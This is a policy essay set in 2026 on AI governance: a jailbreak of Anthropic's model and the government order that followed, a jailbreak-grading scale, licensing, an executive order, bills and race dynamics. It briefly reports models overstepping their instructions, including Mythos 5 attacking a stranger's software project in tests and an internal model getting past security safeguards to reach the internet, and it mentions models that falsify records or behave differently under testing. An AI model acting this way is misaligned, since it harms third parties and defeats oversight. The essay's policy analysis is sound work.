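The new classifier inconveniences programmers because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable already blocked many such requests on purpose, because Anthropic sets its filters to stop requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak fell within this "safety margin". Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders.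 Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra false alarms suggest she was partly right.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this work had begun before the dispute.

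Lutnick's letter of 30 June described the commitments more broadly. Anthropic was to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

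### Four criteria for grading jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
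| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

In the fuller draft, Anthropic combines the scores into a scale from 0 to 4, on which each step is several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

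The jailbreak was easy to use and is now public, but it still scores 0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. It scores high if the government is right that it gave access to Mythos's special abilities. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have focused both sides on whether weaker models could do the same things, which an independent laboratory could test.

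A scale of this kind measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. As open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding which flaw to fix first than for deciding whether a capability should be available.

### A rule about foreigners and a filter that failed for everyone

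The order stopped everyone from using the jailbreak on Fable only because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and so could not carry out the order as written. If it could have, it could have obeyed by cutting off foreigners and leaving Fable running for Americans with the flaw unrepaired. A criminal in Ohio could then have kept using the jailbreak while a hospital in Germany lost the model. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights could also have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from helping with the repair.

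The order makes more sense for Mythos 5, which had no such classifiers to bypass and was protected mainly by the choice of customers. This may explain why it came back first, even though it was less guarded. The government could approve a list of known organisations for Mythos 5, but for a product open to the public it had to rely on the classifiers.

If a Chinese group had gained access, a control on foreign users was at least aimed at the right people, but it would have added little by itself. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, and a group that had got around that ban was unlikely to apply for a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the difficulty to the design of export law, which assumes that a controlled item moves from one country to another. With a model like Fable, the technology stays in the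 United States and people abroad use it remotely.

### Did the order work?

Anthropic responded quickly to the order. The company had kept Fable running despite hours of requests, but it took the model down within five hours of receiving the letter and had a new classifier in less than three weeks. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor, so without the order it would probably have acted more slowly and might not have accepted so many false alarms.

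It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, attackers could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, neither of which the order covered. An official gave a different reason for the shutdown in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a sensible use of an adaptation buffer, and even 18 days could help. It is not publicly known whether agencies used the time that way.

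Defenders also lost access to the model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter, said that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. That would be especially bad, because officials learned of the flaw only when a company told them.

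The shutdown also worked against the administration's policy of spreading American AI abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a reason not to rely on a single supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad. He doubted this would trouble Washington much, because no other country comes close to the United States in chips and data centres.

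The dispute was not about alignment in the strict sense. Fable did what its users asked, and nobody alleged that it had pursued goals of its own or deceived its developer. Anthropic dealt with the problem by improving a separate filter. Lutnick wrote, as Bove reports, that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he seems to have meant that the model and the company now satisfied the government.

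Alignment became an issue less than four weeks after the controls ended, when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in AISI's test. The new classifier could not have prevented the attack, because such filters were off. Anthropic had promised early government testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but had not mentioned testing whether the model would overstep its instructions, so the promised testing might not have revealed the problem either.

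## What can licensing do that export controls and standards cannot?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on a rule about foreigners. A licensing law would have let the government restrict the models directly, whether customers were in the United States or abroad. Licensing is also binding in itself, whereas a technical standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a large buyer requires it.

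Licensing also requires the company to act first. The company has to make its case while the weights are still on its own computers, whereas without licensing, officials have to notice a problem and step in, usually after release. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

### The parts of a licence

Drug approval is an example of how the parts of a licensing system fit together, though each part is harder to design for AI. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to apply (the trigger), submit clinical trial results (the evidence) and wait for a regulator to decide. The regulator may attach conditions, such as sale by prescription only, and can withdraw its approval if patients come to harm. The company can appeal.

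A compute threshold is a convenient trigger for licensing. But as AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, companies can keep a training run just under the threshold, and later training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without crossing it. A capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, measures the danger more directly, but nobody knows the score until the model exists. De Mooy would use either threshold only as a screen to select models for closer examination.

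The evidence might include test results, security audits and records of how the model behaved inside the company. It will often be inconclusive, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Many cases may therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. An inconclusive result keeps the model off the market if the company has to show that the model is safe, but not if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

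An agency needs competent people to judge all this. It can hire its own experts, borrow them from the intelligence services or license private assessors.

De Mooy wants the decision to take one of a few defined forms: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would give written reasons for each decision, and the company could appeal to a different authority. If the review deadline passed without a decision, the company could go ahead. That default would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it might also let a dangerous model through if an understaffed agency had not finished testing it.

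### Security and behaviour in the same licence

Suppose a company applies to release a model that is very good at hacking and sometimes exceeds its instructions. The licence could require the company to keep the weights on isolated machines, restrict which employees can copy them and check who its customers are. The same licence could require the company to provide evidence that the model falsifies records in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, give outside assessors access to the training records and report whenever the model breaks out of a test.

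A licensing regulator can set conditions on both a company's security and its model's behaviour, and adjust one to make up for weakness in the other. If there is little evidence that the model behaves well, the regulator might let the company offer it through a monitored service but forbid publishing the weights. If the company's security is poor, the regulator might refuse to let it train a more capable model until its security improves. An export official deciding on a shipment of chips has no comparable way to assess how a model trained on them will behave.

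Revoking a license can shut down a service overnight, but it does nothing about a copy of the model that has already been stolen.

A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have created a single office, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. It did not become law.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

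The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can then help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that those partners can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no date for release to everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely if its developer agreed.

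The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the administration had little choice, because courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory permit with no basis in statute. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. So it provides a trigger and a deciding body, but no standard for a model to pass and no appeal.

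A voluntary scheme also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. A successful attack could help spread the dangerous capabilities that the review is meant to contain.

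### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government began to influence releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI cooperated but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for broad release.

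*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. Its account of these events comes from OpenAI, Altman and Axios. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

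OpenAI could lawfully have refused, so this was not licensing in the strict sense. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could get a competitor's leading model switched off in an evening. The government therefore had much of a licensing agency's power, without having to give OpenAI any of the protections a licence applicant would normally get, such as a published test or a deadline.

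### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that companies invited to a meeting could see the final version but not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory.

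Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from people at those meetings. An earlier Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), cites them as saying that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials take part, and no single office is in charge.

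Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

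Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index of withheld records lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving lists of partners both before and after they finished the framework. The government pointed only to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the scheme.

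### What would a test of hacking ability miss?

A hacking benchmark measures a model's abilities but not its alignment, which depends on how the model uses them. Two models can have the same score even though only one of them would attack a stranger's software project to finish an exercise.

For example, officials cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and between 25 and 28 July GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. Officials published nothing about their review, so it may have covered more than hacking, but the order does not direct them to test whether a model stays within its instructions.

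The trigger still has some value for alignment because it singles out models that can break into computers, which do more damage if they are misaligned. But it would miss a model with modest hacking ability that tampers with the training of its successor or quietly falsifies the research it was asked to do. It would also miss a model that is dangerous because it knows a great deal about pathogens.

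Another weakness is that the review happens late. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, but a company might use a model internally for months before then. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an internal model. The limits on employees' access might reduce the danger from internal models during the 30 days of review, but not before.

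Reviewing one model at a time can also miss what many agents do together. De Mooy argued in early August that assessors should examine whole systems of agents, including the tools and data they can reach and how failures spread between them. This applies to the Hugging Face attack, because testing a single agent would not have revealed what the group could do.

The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios. Officials could see a model's hacking score before release without ever learning from the developer how the model had behaved inside the company. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy here, from encoding human values in AI to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

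### Do the bills and state laws require approval?

None of the main measures requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. They mostly require disclosure, and some add a power to intervene in an emergency.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, goes furthest in examining companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. These include stolen weights and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly outside audit and a published safety framework. The framework would have to cover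 the security of the weights and decisions about whether to release a model or use it internally.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would have to hire an "independent verification organisation". The government would license these assessors rather than the models. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems. But few companies are that large, and each would choose its own assessor, so an assessor might still hesitate to offend a client it could not replace.

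The Act's central standard is also vague. It deems protection adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that to justify a great deal of danger, and nobody can reliably quantify either the benefits or the risk.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one in internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew it with new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on the same grounds by any other means. That limit would discourage another order like the one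 in June, but an official could try to avoid it by citing a different danger, such as diversion to a foreign military.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the grounds for an order would include loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied a shutdown order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

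Tom's Hardware describes the covered companies as those earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing to train. Roll Call (2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency would settle the details. If the final rules followed that description closely, they might leave out an internal model that earns nothing, even though the bill came after an incident involving such a model.

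Senate negotiators have discussed something closer to licensing. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. This would be a veto rather than a licence, because a company could release its model unless the government objected. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

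Neither House bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that bill still before two committees in early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any of these bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

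The states have acted sooner. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, so it too became mainly a disclosure law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties of this kind, and Trahan's summary lists both laws as targets.

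### The argument over licensing

Disclosure laws make a company's plans public, but a company can disclose a worrying result and release the model anyway. Supporters of licensing want someone outside the company to be able to block a release beforehand. Licensing would also give testers the access they now have to request. AISI could not insist on seeing Mythos 5.1, but a licensing agency could refuse to consider licensing a model it had not tested.

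Even severe critics of the administration accept part of this argument. De Mooy calls review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress thinks presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The events of June suggest that a government without a licensing law will still intervene when it is alarmed enough.

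OpenAI also supports mandatory evaluations, which makes some critics more suspicious. Just Security argues that leading companies can use official approval to look responsible while keeping competitors out. The executive order calls for agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. One law firm advised clients to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview of the framework.

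High thresholds partly address this worry because they spare small companies the cost of applying. But they do not stop large companies from shaping the rules or choosing which customers get a model first. Published criteria for trusted partners would help more, since an excluded company could at least show that it met them.

Secrecy is easier to fix than officials have suggested. They could keep the test questions classified and publish the score that triggers a review. De Mooy compares this with encryption, where export rules have long stated the relevant key lengths while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. A hostile state would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can contest it.

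Political abuse is harder to deal with. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. These cases are hypothetical, but organizations across political lines share the concern.

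Supporters reply that officials can already apply such pressure, and that a statute would require them to give reasons and meet deadlines, and would let companies challenge their decisions in court. Those protections help companies that can afford a lawsuit. But a court victory after 45 days may still come too late if a rival has launched a similar model in the meantime, so many companies might prefer to give officials what they want. A licensing law would somewhat limit an abusive government, but it would also give that government a permanent means of pressuring companies.

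Licensing has drawbacks even when officials act honestly. RANE warns that delays could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. The best closed models are roughly three months ahead of the best downloadable ones, and a 30-day wait is a third of that lead. The voluntary framework also has no power over Chinese developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration was considering whether to include open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). A compulsory licence could stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model, but people could still download it from elsewhere.

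The most serious objection to using licensing for alignment is that the tests are too weak to justify either approving or refusing a model. METR had far more information than most regulators have, yet it could not confirm the case Anthropic made for its own models. An approval based on such evidence might reassure people who should stay cautious, and a refusal might be little more than a guess.

Regulating companies instead of models avoids some of this difficulty, because officials can already check whether a developer secures its weights, monitors its agents, reports incidents and lets assessors see its records. Officials can also cover models in internal use, without waiting for a release or deciding exactly when a modified model counts as new. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by basing its heavier duties on revenue and spending. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay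 Obernolte says this leaves smaller innovators free to spend their time building technology.

Company size is an imperfect guide to danger. A small firm could retrain a powerful open-weight model for hacking at little cost and fall below every threshold, and a careful company can still produce a misaligned model. A sensible licensing system for the next few years would probably combine duties that apply to the largest developers at all times with a power to stop a particular model when specific evidence, such as an attack by its agents, shows that it is unsafe.

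| | Export controls | Licensing | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object** | A transfer to a foreign country or person | The development or release of a model, at home or abroad | A property of a product, or the way a company works |
| **Trigger** | The item, its destination, its user or its use | Compute, a dangerous capability or the size of the developer | A law, contract or buyer that demands compliance |
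| **Evidence** | Chip specifications, the customer's identity and the intended use | Test results, security audits and incident records | The result of a specified test or audit |
| **Institution** | The Bureau of Industry and Security in the United States | A licensing agency, possibly with licensed private assessors | Standards bodies write the requirement and auditors or laboratories check it |
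| **Sanction** | Refusal of a licence, fines and prosecution | Refusal, suspension or revocation, as well as fines | Loss of a certificate or a sale, and legal penalties only where a law adopts the standard |
| **Typical failure** | The buyer rents chips abroad or distils a model instead | Officials approve a model on weak evidence, or use approval to reward friends | The model passes the test and behaves differently elsewhere |

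## Does a longer lead over rivals make developers more careful?

Testing, licensing and outside review all take time. A company two years ahead of its nearest rival can spare a month for them more easily than a company one month ahead. The main argument that diffusion control helps alignment is that if export controls hold rivals back, the leading developers can slow down for safety and still finish first.

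### The case for a buffer

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made this argument most clearly. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, neither would stop, because both would have strong economic and military reasons to continue.

A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, for example with export controls. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls lengthen the lead without reducing that time. Amodei accepted a common objection to AI regulation, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. He saw export controls as the best way around this problem, though he admitted that the approach "may be futile".

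In an essay two months later, Amodei called the extra time a "security buffer" and wanted to use it for interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. He hoped the research would produce something like an MRI scan that could find a tendency to lie or seek power. He expected this within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, which he thought might decide whether the scan worked in time. A year's delay could matter a great deal if Anthropic met its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but a two-year lead would not be enough if the research took until 2032.

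Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes Washington would want to use its lead that way. They also point to the risk of a preventive attack, and note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

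In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei credits chip controls with a major part in the American lead and wants to tighten them. But he also wants third-party testing of frontier models to be compulsory and the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. He had earlier told ChinaTalk that American companies can slow down together because one law can bind them all, whereas no such law can bind both the United States and China.

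Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting them. His argument could still be right, and a simple model helps show what it depends on.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster.

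A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The runner-up has two options.

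- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up for being less capable, it has to set its safety just below *s* − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so it can expect almost *s* − Δ.

The runner-up will overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

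*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate steps, but it follows from the values they give to winning, losing and disaster.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it holds back or overtakes, so it has no reason to reduce its own safety to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from holding back and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

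| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Restriction doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Restriction doubles the lead and the enmity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Restriction raises the lead by half and enmity by a fifth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |

So the model supports Amodei's argument if the rival's attitude stays the same. But safety in the model depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a restriction makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. If it doubles both, the leader's level of care doesn't change.

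The model also supports keeping competitors out altogether, because the best two teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. If enmity is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. An export control that removed some countries from the race would therefore reduce the risk, provided it did not embitter those that remained.

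In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows it is close behind has good reason to cut corners, but without that knowledge it cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. In reality, public benchmarks give developers a fair idea of where they stand.

### What the model leaves out

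Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. For example, they assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and they calculate where the race settles instead of following it over time. Their model also leaves out theft and distillation, so a runner-up cannot catch up by copying the leader.

A more serious omission for Amodei's argument is that the model gives the leader no use for its lead except safety. The leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it uses as much of its lead for safety as it can. A real company could instead use the lead to sell a better product, raise money or start on its next AI system. The model shows how careful a leader could be and still win, but it assumes that the leader wants to be careful.

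The model also assumes that a team can choose to be completely safe. Nobody yet knows how to build a superhuman system that is certain to be aligned, even by working slowly. Amodei values time because researchers might learn how to do this, but the model does not include such learning.

Finally, a leader has to guard against the rival most likely to overtake it, which may not be the one an export control affects. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.2, with an enmity of 0.5, and leads another American company by only 0.05, with an enmity of 0.25. By the same formula, the leader could raise its safety to 0.4 before the Chinese company would overtake it, but the other American company would overtake it at anything above 0.2. So doubling the lead over the Chinese company would still leave the leader's safety at 0.2.

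Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Chip export controls do not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Amodei proposes a law that would bind both companies, but Congress has not passed one. Until it does, competition between American companies can use up much of the time that export controls gain over Chinese developers.

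### Does denial provoke a race?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging their projects. Export controls instead withhold technology. A government that cannot buy chips from a rival today may reasonably expect worse treatment if that rival builds superintelligence first.

Very high enmity can make a government accept a high risk of disaster. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. An official who believed the slogan would have an enmity above 1, which is outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

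Rendall and colleagues think the United States could bring about the race it fears. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may gain from exaggerating the threat. But if the United States acts on the story, China may feel compelled to race. Both countries would then have less time and money for alignment research, and more reason to keep their work secret.

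This argument is stronger against an all-out race than against chip controls. The controls could plausibly provoke China into racing, but Rendall and colleagues do not show that they have. After four years of controls, they still see no obvious Chinese race, which is some evidence against the effect, though it may be slow or Beijing may be hiding it. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips could also shorten the American lead later, even without a rush to superintelligence.

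There is better evidence that talk of a race weakens regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He gives several examples from 2025. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The US House of Representatives passed the moratorium, but it did not become law. OpenAI, advising the government, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". At a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

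A government that believes it is in a race can easily favour both chip controls and weaker safety rules. The Trump administration, for example, has called for stricter enforcement of controls while promising to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". A longer lead may not make developers more careful in that case, because the government's reason for seeking the lead, its belief that it is in a race, is also a reason to go faster.

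Abiri also argues that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months, so he thinks it makes no sense to give up lasting safety rules for a temporary advantage. This is a problem for Amodei too, since developers have no extra time to be careful once their lead is gone. But a small gap in test scores may still take months to close, and Amodei's own estimate for late 2026 leaves some time.

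Abiri also says that good regulation often helps innovation, and cites research on environmental rules that found only small effects on competitiveness. If safety rules delayed developers only slightly, even companies in a close race could follow them, and a lead would be less necessary. That seems plausible for a duty to report incidents. It is much less plausible for postponing a more powerful system, the precaution that Amodei most wants a lead to make possible.

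Abiri criticizes deregulation, and a government could restrict chip exports while regulating its own companies strictly. Amodei recommends doing both, but so far only the export controls are in force.

### How have leading developers used their lead?

Until 2026 there was little to suggest that the leading companies would slow down voluntarily. In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries would do so. He compared resisting the market to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe", and thought that only truly compelling evidence of danger could make a slowdown barely possible.

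Two companies have since slowed part of their work. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The Chinese business news outlet Yicai, in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), reports that OpenAI also paused evaluation of those models to work on safety, and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

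Anthropic went further by acting without an incident of its own to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Yicai reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it has not met its safety standards by January. The company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

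Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. In his 2025 example, Amodei proposed using a quarter of a two-year lead. Anthropic is using roughly the same share, or somewhat less, but the lead is much shorter, so it gains weeks instead of months.

Anthropic also took a larger risk with its American competitors, which are only a few months behind or ahead and are not held back by export controls. This suggests that the lead over China was not the main reason for the delay. Amodei (2026) gives a different reason in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing very quickly since about the summer, and he had become convinced that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. OpenAI's delay followed a specific failure. Both companies slowed down when they became more worried, and there is no sign that their leads had just grown.

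The lead may still have helped, because a worried chief executive can more easily wait six weeks if no Chinese company is likely to take the lead in that time. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. But we can't know whether Anthropic would have waited that autumn if China had been level with the United States.

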